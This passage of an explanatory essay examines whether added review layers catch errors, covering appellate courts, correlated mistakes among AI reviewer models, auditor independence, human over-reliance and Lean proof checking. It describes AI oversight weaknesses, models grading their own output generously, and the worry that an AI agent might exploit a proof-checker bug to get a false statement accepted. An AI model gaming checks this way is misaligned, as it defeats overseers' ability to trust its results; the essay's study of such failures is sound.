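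Garrett's figures therefore don't prove that appeals courts are as bad as the arbitrary court in the table. But even if courts actually reversed 20 percent of innocent people's convictions, an affirmance would be only weak evidence of guilt, since it would lower a 5 percent chance of innocence to about 4.5 percent. With only 121 people in each group, chance could also have hidden a real tendency to reverse innocent people's convictions 6 or 7 percentage points more often than the others', but even then an affirmance would have meant very little.

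In Poliscidata's *Do Appellate Courts Correct Errors?* (2025), Edwards concludes more harshly from the same figures that appeals courts "objectively fail" at their job in the most serious cases. That goes too far, partly because the figures leave out the courts' successes and partly because appeals mostly test procedure. A court that affirms a conviction has usually decided that the trial was fair enough, which can be true even if the defendant is innocent. Few exonerees asked a court to reconsider the facts, and only a handful claimed new evidence of innocence before the DNA tests.

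### Why the courts missed the false evidence

According to Garrett, no court reversed an exoneree's conviction because of a challenge to an eyewitness. Half of those who had falsely confessed challenged the confession, and none of them won. No exoneree brought a federal claim that directly attacked the forensic evidence.

Courts also rejected many claims by finding that an error was harmless, which means the conviction stands because the other evidence was so strong that the error probably made no difference. In some of these cases the judges called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". Suppose a prosecutor makes an improper remark, but it seems trivial because the victim and two other witnesses identify the defendant. If all three are mistaken, perhaps because they saw the same misleading photograph, a court that finds the remark harmless is relying on false evidence.

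A shared blind spot would produce high affirmance rates, because juries and appeals judges rely on the same record and may both trust eyewitnesses too much. But deference would produce much the same rates, because appeals judges seldom second-guess a jury about whom to believe. Garrett's data can't distinguish judges who believed the witness from judges who doubted the witness but felt bound by the verdict. The difference matters for reform, because judges who have doubts need more power to act on them, while judges who have none need better information about how eyewitnesses go wrong.

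New information did not always help, either. According to Poliscidata's account of Garrett's study, courts denied relief to at least twelve exonerees after early DNA results had excluded them. State executives had to pardon 41 of the 200 exonerees, often because no court was available to hear their claims. Some countries and states have since set up commissions to investigate old convictions.

### What the rate can support

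An affirmance rate alone is enough for forecasting. A client who asks about the odds of winning an appeal should be told they are around one in ten, adjusted for the type of case. The rate also puts an upper limit on correction, since a court that reverses 10 percent of the decisions it reviews can't be correcting more than 10 percent of them.

Claims about accuracy need more evidence than affirmance rates. *Beware of Numbers* (2002), which Judge Harry Edwards co-wrote, criticizes researchers who inferred from federal reversal rates that appeals judges were biased against plaintiffs. The database they used contained very little about what the litigants had argued, so it couldn't show whether one side simply had better appeals. The criticism applies equally to anyone who cites the same rates as proof that trial judges are reliable.

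The U.S. Justice Department made a version of that mistake in February 2026, when it issued an interim rule on the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions. Under the rule, the board would hear an appeal only if a majority of its members voted to accept it. CGRS (2026), a refugee-law center, opposed the rule. The department argued in part that relatively few immigration appeals end in reversal. Weiss, a critic of the change, accepts that reversals are rare but disputes what the department concludes from it. Few reversals could mean that immigration judges make few mistakes, or that the board overlooks them. And if the threat of appeal makes judges more careful, their past record isn't a safe guide to what they will do once most of that threat is gone.

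Some claims about reviewers can be tested without knowing the right answer. An experiment like Edwards's, or random assignment of cases to panels, can show that something other than the merits is affecting the outcome. The company with the drug reports could easily copy the experiment by giving its arbiter the same report in two separate runs, once with a note that both reviewers had passed it and once with a note that both had objected, with no reasons in either note. If the verdict changes with the note, the arbiter is partly repeating the reviewers' judgment.

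To learn how many wrong decisions get through, the company or the court needs to apply an external check to a random sample of decisions. DNA tests on a random sample of old convictions with preserved evidence would cover people who won their appeals, people who lost and people who never appealed. This would avoid the gap in Garrett's data, but the sample would still be limited to crimes that leave biological evidence.

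## How far AI reviewers make the same errors

Courts seldom find out which of their decisions were wrong, but researchers can give AI models thousands of questions with known answers and count how often the models get the same ones wrong. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 found many more shared errors than there would be if the models erred independently. Their estimates differ, partly because they measure different things.

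### Nine models worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

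Kohli then simulated a majority vote in which each model kept its own pattern of mistakes but erred independently of the others on items of similar difficulty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Best single model | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |

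The panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below independent voting. The best single model matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two datasets, but a company would need labeled examples to identify that model.

On MNLI, the models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, 9 / (1 + 8ρ), the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. They would be worth two if ρ were about 0.44, the correlation Kohli measured on RewardBench, a test in which a model picks the better of two answers.

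All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9 percent) were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using only the best model from each of the seven families didn't help either, because those seven were equivalent to just 1.9 independent models. People also share errors, but less often. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

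A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI models to check product labels for online shops, estimated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members. The error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

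### Agreement on the same wrong answer

If two models get a question wrong but give different answers, anyone comparing them can see that at least one is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same answer. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm, with 71 models, and one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349. On Helm, the two wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

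Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models. On Helm, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, and the rate was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added only about 5 points, compared with about 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared base architecture.

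Models from the same developer tend to make similar errors, which is easy to understand because they often share training data and methods. It is harder to explain why more accurate models do too. They may get only the hard questions wrong, and may all choose the same tempting answer. Or developers may be training their best models on increasingly similar material.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and this is evidence against question difficulty as the main reason.

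The errors of more recent models overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three companies' models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers from a newer version of RewardBench. Each model picked the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Five smaller models were right only 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

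Hossain and colleagues also combined those five smaller models with six leading ones, including three from Google. The smaller models made different mistakes, but also far more of them. As a result, the eleven were equivalent to 3.8 independent models, but their majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved as a group of three.

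### Copies of one model

A company might run the same model several times and treat the runs as separate reviewers. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested repeated runs of the same model with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The researchers assigned each simulated player one of two hidden conventions for what a hint means. A model then read the transcript of a game's first two rounds and inferred each player's convention. They ran every model four times on each of 250 games.

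Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong about the same player between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as independent errors would allow, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure was 3.5. The gap between single and joint errors is clearest for players who had received a hint, which was the only evidence of their convention:

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
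|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many individual errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it failed together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the other three all did the same 78 percent of the time. Letting it reason longer, with 13 times as much text per answer, did not make it more accurate about these players.

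Li and Hai found the same problem when they collected votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. The median estimated correlation between the scores underlying a model's votes on repeated runs was 1.00. Taking the majority vote of three runs barely helped.

### Generous marks for similar models

Shared errors also distort the grades that one model gives another. A reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as right. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the one supplying the key got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same developer.

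Goel and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to any model that makes similar mistakes. They defined similarity as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where the chance level allows for how accurate the two models are. Nine models then graded other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers.

All nine reviewers gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen had scored 41 percent and the Llama 51 percent, so the reviewer ranked the two models in the wrong order. The researchers could not vary similarity directly, so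 the correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

A related bias appears in work without an answer key. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the company with the drug reports used one model as both writer and arbiter, the model could likewise favor its own weak draft.

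### Reviews of scientific papers

The work of an AI review stack is more like reviewing a scientific paper than answering multiple-choice questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each model could raise up to five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the models and the journals' human reviewers.

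The scientists rated 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers repeated one another more often than the human reviewers did. When two criticisms came from different AI reviewers, they made the same point about the same part of the paper about 21 percent of the time. For criticisms from two human reviewers, it was about 3 percent.

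This overlap doesn't measure how often reviewers make the same errors, because more than 80 percent of the AI criticisms were correct, and two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw. The limit of five criticisms may also have steered the models toward the most obvious problems, while human reviewers raised almost nine on average. Another model, GPT-5.4, decided which criticisms matched, though it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of a test sample.

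The criticisms that all three AI reviewers missed are better evidence of a shared blind spot. On average, a single AI reviewer raised 36 percent of the human criticisms that scientists rated correct, significant and well supported. The three together raised 59 percent, so all three missed 41 percent. If each had missed 64 percent independently, all three would have missed only about 26 percent. The five-item limit probably explains some of these omissions, and some of the criticisms may have been harder to think of.

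The scientists also noted mistakes typical of AI reviewers, the most common of which was ignoring what a particular field considers normal. GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper included the objection that the analysis wasn't documented well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps that information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. A second model that had learned the same general rules about reproducibility could easily produce the same objection, and an arbiter might take their agreement as confirmation.

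### Getting more from dependent votes

A majority vote uses only the number of votes on each side. When errors are correlated, it also matters which reviewers agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues use this in what they call dependence-aware aggregation. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, their most general method calculates

log-odds of yes = b + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where Jⱼ is 1 if model j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The number aⱼ is the weight of that model's vote, and bⱼₖ is an adjustment for when models j and k both vote yes. If two models tend to say yes together when the true answer is no, bⱼₖ is negative and their agreement counts for less. The method learns these numbers from a large set of votes without knowing the correct answers.

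An extreme example, similar to one of their proofs, shows what vote patterns can reveal. Suppose ten models each toss their own coin to judge a sound report, but all follow a single toss to judge a false one. Each model approves half of the sound reports and half of the false ones, so a single vote gives no information about whether a report is sound. But the ten always agree on a false report and agree on a sound one only once in 512 times. A rule that treats unanimous votes as a sign of a false report can therefore identify the false reports almost perfectly, even when all ten models approve them.

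Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six models on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Dependence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| Toxicity | 69 | 72 | 79 |
| Summaries | 60 | 61 | 68 |

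These gains of 7 or 8 points over weighted voting do not necessarily conflict with Kohli's finding that established methods close at most 11 percent of the gap between a panel and independent voting. The two methods behind that limit could not discount agreement between models that fail together, because one assumes that errors are independent once the correct answer is known and the other weights each model only by its accuracy. The first did best on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent, closing 0.8 points of the 7.6-point gap. Kohli also tried a method that does use correlations. It closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

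Kohli's result therefore doesn't rule out larger gains from modeling dependence. An 8-point improvement on MNLI would close more than a third of the gap. But nobody has shown that the newer method would achieve this, because Balasubramanian and colleagues used other models and tasks. They also did not calculate what independent voters would have scored.

Li and Hai found a much smaller benefit. They chose how many approvals to require based on whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting something was worse. This reduced their measure of expected loss from 60.3 under a simple majority to 52.5, and taking correlations into account reduced it further to 50.8. But their rules only counted approvals and couldn't take into account which reviewers had approved.

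No method of combining votes can recover information that none of the reviewers has. If a common cause leads three reviewers to approve a false draft, their votes are identical to those for a sound draft that all three approved. Similarly, when nine models in Kohli's test agree on a wrong answer, their votes are identical to those on items where the same answer is right and they agree on it. Someone has to look at the item again or find other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

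### What the measurements leave open

All of these figures depend on the labels that researchers treat as correct. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. Each model errs on 5 percent of them, independently of the other, and 3 percent of the labels are wrong. Where the label is wrong, both models are usually right, so the test marks both wrong. Their measured errors then have a correlation of about 0.33, although their real errors are uncorrelated.

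Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels by changing up to 10 percent of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. However, they reported this check for their smaller models, which were wrong 37 percent of the time. A few wrong labels matter much more for models that are rarely wrong. A wrong label can also hide a shared error. Kohli avoided the newer RewardBench because AI models helped produce some of its labels, and a mistake that those models share with the reviewers would count as a correct answer.

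Wrong labels might also explain some of the most striking results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev confidently contradicted the label in 83 cases for which three language models had also given verdicts. The median of the three matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. The models could share a severe blind spot, or some of the labels could be wrong. Wrong labels are less likely to explain Li and Hai's results because their experiments included planted arithmetic mistakes and programs that demonstrably failed their tests. Across their four tasks, the scores underlying the models' votes still correlated at about 0.6 between models from different families.

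That 0.6 is not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, because a correlation of 0.6 between underlying scores produces a correlation of at most about 0.41 between the votes themselves when two models have the same error rate. The choice of measure can change the conclusion even for a single panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on Kohli's three types of task. Judged by right and wrong answers, the panel was worth about two votes. Judged by how well it reproduced the way people's answers were divided, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. Judged by how varied its departures from those answers were, it was worth between 4.2 and 6.5, so a panel can make many different mistakes and still give a poor picture of what people think.

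Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem comes from hard items. Kohli attributes only 7 percent of the shortfall on MNLI to difficulty, while Beaumaster and Schrater attribute most of their models' joint failures to it. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and Beaumaster and Schrater infer it from how often the AI models got the item wrong. If people find an item easy but most models get it wrong, it counts as difficult only by Beaumaster and Schrater's measure, and "difficulty" is then almost another name for a shared blind spot. Beaumaster and Schrater also found that copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy predicted, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation for that model.

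The results may not carry over to contested questions. In the toxicity test, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of the human raters said so. If six models disagree with a narrow majority of raters, they may share a standard, like two judges who accept the same level of risk when granting bail. Calling that an error assumes the majority is right. Experts also disagree more on questions of judgment. When two scientists rated the same criticism of a paper, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct but only 60 percent of the time on how significant it was. A company can measure how often its reviewers make the same mistake about the number of strokes in a drug trial, but their errors could be more or less correlated when they judge whether the drug is promising.

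## Whether another AI review layer adds an independent check

Suppose the company with the drug reports has two reviewer models and is thinking of adding a third. The case for doing so is roughly this:

1. Each reviewer catches some false reports.
2. The new reviewer would catch some that the others miss.
3. The new reviewer would cost less than the harm it prevents.
4. So the company should add it.

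Few people would dispute the first premise, and the third depends heavily on the second. In the earlier example with a common cause, two reviewers let through about 105 of the 2,000 false reports among 10,000 drafts. A third reviewer with the same weakness stops only 5 of those 105, while one that independently misses 10 percent of false reports stops about 95. If each review costs $5, having a third reviewer check the 8,105 reports that passed the first two costs about $40,500. If each false report does $5,000 of harm, the reviewer with the shared weakness prevents about $25,000 of harm and the independent one about $475,000.

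A redundant layer can even slightly increase the share of released reports that are false. Suppose the third reviewer misses everything the first two missed and wrongly blocks 1 percent of sound reports. The company still releases 105 false reports but 80 fewer sound ones, so the false share rises from 1.30 to 1.31 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis showing that this happens whenever a second check misses everything the first one missed and blocks any reports.

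### Adding another model

The cheapest option is to run the same model again, which helps when the model misses an error only occasionally. In one of Zietsman's experiments, Claude caught an error in a share ownership calculation in four out of five runs, so a second run would probably have caught it after the one miss. But Claude missed an error in an interest rate calculation in all five runs, and a sixth run would probably have missed it too.

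A model from the same family, or from another developer, may have different blind spots. Zietsman tested four models, including both kinds, on five planted errors. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, and Amazon Q ran on an older Claude model that Amazon had adapted. The table shows how many times out of five each model caught the error.

| Planted error | Claude | Amazon Q | Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
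| Aviation fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Adding Amazon Q to Claude would have stopped no further errors. The two often disagreed, which could look like independence, but Amazon Q caught nothing that Claude missed. Codex comes from a different developer, yet it caught and missed exactly the same errors as Claude. Only adding Gemini would have stopped more errors.

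Five errors are too few to rank the models, but they show that using a different developer's model doesn't guarantee different blind spots. Ghanem says developers train on much of the same public material, and cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Before paying for a new reviewer, the company could give it false reports that the current reviewers passed and count how many it rejects.

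### Checking code against code

Zietsman argues that a good reviewer needs two things that people often confuse: diversity, meaning blind spots that differ from the writer's, and an external reference, such as a specification, that shows what the work should be. A reviewer that is a different model but has no specification is still, in Zietsman's words, "checking code against code, not code against intent".

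Zietsman discovered the value of a reference partly by accident. In the experiment with the interest rates, comments in the programs originally stated the correct rules, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral ones and ran the test again. Claude still caught three of the five errors every time, because the code itself contained clues. But the interest-rate program drew a straight line between known rates where bond markets conventionally use a logarithmic formula, and the code contained no clue to that convention. In every run, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and judged the program correct, while a test written from the convention caught the error.

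"Code against code" is a little too strong, though. Gemini had no specification when it caught the swapped fuel reserves, so it had probably learned the rule in training. A model can use what it has learned as a reference, but nobody knows in advance which rules it has learned correctly, and its training doesn't help with a rule that exists only in a company's unpublished policy.

Giving a model a specification to read doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zietsman cites studies by Jin and Chen in which models often misjudged whether code met requirements written in ordinary language, and sometimes rejected correct code. An executable test is more reliable because a computer runs the program and compares the result with the required one. Zietsman wrote tests that caught every planted error, but knew where the errors were when writing them. A test also can't reveal that the specification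 itself is wrong.

The company could have a program recompute each figure in a drug report from the clinical trial's data. The program would catch a wrong stroke count no matter how many models had missed it, but it would not catch the omission of a second trial that found no benefit.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

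| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the audited system? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The audited system |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organization pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that fabricates records from the start |
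| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No component that learned from data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

Suppose the reviewers are copies of the writer model, run by a separate team at the company, and rely on the writer's notes. They get a 1 for control and a 0 for each of the other two questions. Switching to another developer's model and tools would raise the second grade to 2, but the overall grade would stay at 0 because the reviewers would still rely on the writer's notes, which could misreport its sources.

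To estimate how much such weaknesses matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander model an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. An internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to look for faults the first one missed. They assume that each agent misses 10 percent of faults and that 90 percent of those misses have a common cause. The second agent then catches about 9.9 of every 100 faults the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60 percent of what the second agent catches, so it reports about 5.9 of those 100 faults.

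That 5.9 percent applies to only two of the four types of fault they consider. The audit finds no faults of the other two types, because its logs can't reveal tampering. The figure is based on assumptions rather than measurements, and it ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent when they vary the common-cause share between 80 and 95 percent and the reporting rate between 40 and 80 percent. A high common-cause share is plausible for copies of one model, since copies of Claude Opus 5.5 usually failed together in the Hanabi experiment. But Hanabi is a card game, and nobody has measured the share for audits.

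Taking the lowest grade makes most sense against an adversary, who can attack whichever part of the audit is weakest. It is less useful for comparing audits. In the model, an internal team with no shared components and tamper-proof records finds about 52 percent of its worst type of fault, while a regulator's auditor with editable logs finds none, yet both get an overall grade of 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

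None of the grades shows whether the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web pages whose software stopped reading each file at 8,388,608 bytes. It read exactly that much at 74 addresses, so those records may cover only the beginning of the file. They could mislead even though nobody had tampered with them. A reviewer that receives only the first half of a clinical trial's report could be misled in the same way.

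### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians have a way to check proofs that doesn't rely on judgment. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular language for writing such proofs.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. A program called nanoda checked it in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

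The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same family of models that Alpöge had used to find the proof. The verdict came from the checking programs, not from Claude, and anyone could run them again. If Claude had been judging the proof, the shared model family would have been a serious weakness.

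Proof checkers can have bugs too. According to a release note from Lean (2026), Lean's developers fixed a bug in July 2026 that let a malicious program get Lean's core checker to accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Nanoda didn't have that bug but had recently had a different one, and the researcher Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with different bugs would rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but they offer much less protection against someone who searches for a proof that triggers both bugs.

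Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs that let a proof checker accept a false statement, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, but Breitner thought the real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false statement. He wrote one, con-leche, in time for the Riemann proof. Its guarantee still assumes that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, but mathematicians already rely on those axioms.

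### Whether the statement says what people meant

A checker can show that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement to see whether it means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty version says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore has no valid proof. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the theorem would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

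In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that it had passed Lean could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

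The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had stated it formally 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Other statements are much harder to read. The formal classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

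Contested judgments have no equivalent of Lean because people don't agree on premises from which the answer would follow. If the company defined a "promising" drug as one that reduced strokes by at least 20 percent in two trials, a program could apply that definition perfectly, but experts who disagree about whether the drug is promising would then disagree about the definition. Similarly, with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park, a program can check whether toy cars are on a list of banned vehicles, but somebody has to decide whether to put them there. Ghanem argues that this decision belongs to the people the system is meant to serve.

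### People who see the verdict first

A human reviewer seems a natural choice when no mechanical check is available. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade for shared components to a human reviewer who redoes a check, but they warn that people and models can still find the same cases hard. People and models can also learn the same mistakes, since models learn largely from what people have written. For example, a doctor who remembers the false figure from the retracted paper will approve it, as the models do.

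Ghanem replies that people only need to share fewer blind spots with the writer model than another model would. He cites research on images altered to fool AI classifiers. The alterations influenced people only under severe time limits, and much less than they influenced the models. This is weak support for human review of drug reports, where the difficulty is knowing the facts rather than recognizing a picture.

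A person who sees the model's answer first can lose whatever independence they had. In a study by Perry and colleagues that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to think their code was secure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people who supervise reliable automation, including experts, stop checking it properly, and that training doesn't prevent this.

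Suppose a doctor working alone would catch 60 percent of the false reports that the two models passed, or 63 of the 105. If the doctor sees the models' approvals and accepts half the reports without checking, the doctor would catch only about 32. The company's records would still show that a doctor had approved every report.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people were less likely to over-rely on a machine when they had to form their own judgment before seeing its answer. The company could therefore have the doctor record a verdict before seeing the models' comments, which may contain an objection the doctor missed. The doctor may also be able to stop a release, but that helps only if the doctor notices that something is wrong.

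### When extra layers make reviewers less careful

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added guard can be a new source of failure, for example by helping thieves from the inside. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

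Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three problems Sagan described. Common failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Sagan accepted that his argument doesn't rule out a large benefit from extra guards.

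Shirking does the most damage when the new layer catches few errors that the others miss. Suppose a model and a doctor each miss 10 percent of false reports independently, so 20 of the 2,000 get past both. If the company adds a copy of the model that catches nothing new, and the doctor relaxes and misses 15 percent, 30 get through. If the new reviewer instead missed 10 percent independently of the other two, only 3 would get through, even with the less careful doctor.

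A model's verdicts may change if its instructions include a statement that other reviewers will also check the report. The company can test this by having the model review the same reports with and without that statement.

Overconfidence could also cancel a small benefit. Adding a third model that shares the common cause reduces the number of false reports released from 105 to 100. If the company then relies too much on the extra review and hurries its writers, and the share of false drafts rises from 20 to 21 percent, the number returns to 105.

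## Ways of reopening a final court decision

Some errors get past every level of review, so a legal system also needs ways to correct a final decision. These differ in who may ask for a correction, what the applicant must show, who decides, and whether success changes the original case or only the rule for later ones. They also differ in how much they reduce legal certainty.

| Path | Who may ask | Ground | Who decides | What changes | Cost in certainty |
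|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian review petition | Usually a party | Plain error or new evidence | Normally the same judges | The case and any rule it set | Low if judges keep to the grounds |
| Indian curative petition | A party whose review failed | Unfair procedure or grave injustice | Senior judges, plus the original ones if available | The case and any rule it set | Low while rare, but with no fixed deadline |
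| House of Lords' 1966 statement | A party to a later case | The old rule is wrong | The judges in the later case | The rule | Higher where people relied on the rule |
| Setting aside, as in *Pinochet* | The losing party | Unfair procedure | Different judges of the same court | The case | Low, as the ground seldom arises |
| UK Criminal Cases Review Commission | A convicted person | New evidence or argument that might succeed | An appeal court | The conviction | Low for anyone outside the case |
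| Horizon Act | Nobody needs to ask | Membership of a defined group | Parliament | Hundreds of convictions | High if Parliament makes a habit of it |
| Constitutional amendment | Legislators | Any | Legislators, often with the states | The rule | Low, because it is slow and public |

### Asking the same judges again

A party that loses in India's Supreme Court can file a review petition. The grounds are narrow, as Kumar explains in *How final are decisions of the Supreme Court?* In civil cases, they are new evidence that the party could not have found earlier, an error apparent on the face of the record, or a closely similar reason. An error that takes a long search to find is not a ground for review, and neither is the possibility of a second reasonable view or a later ruling that changes the law.

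The judges who decided the case normally consider the petition, and they dismiss most petitions without a hearing. Having the same judges consider it has the same weakness as the rehearing procedure in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, where the majority judged the importance of its own omission. Some litigants wait for a judge to retire before they file, a practice the Court has criticized. Kumar notes that many successful petitions went to a changed group of judges. New judges may see the error more easily, or they may hold different views.

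The Court allowed 140 review petitions between 2010 and July 2021, or about 12 a year, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Curative Petitions* (2021). The ministry did not report how many people applied, so we can't calculate a success rate from this figure.

### India's curative petition

In *Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra* (2002), five judges considered what to do when a review has failed but a serious injustice remains. They created the curative petition, a last request to the same court. A petitioner is entitled to relief if the judgment harmed someone who had no chance to be heard, or if a judge failed to disclose a connection with the case or the parties. The judges declined to give a complete list of grounds, and said the Court could also act to prevent abuse of its process or a gross miscarriage of justice.

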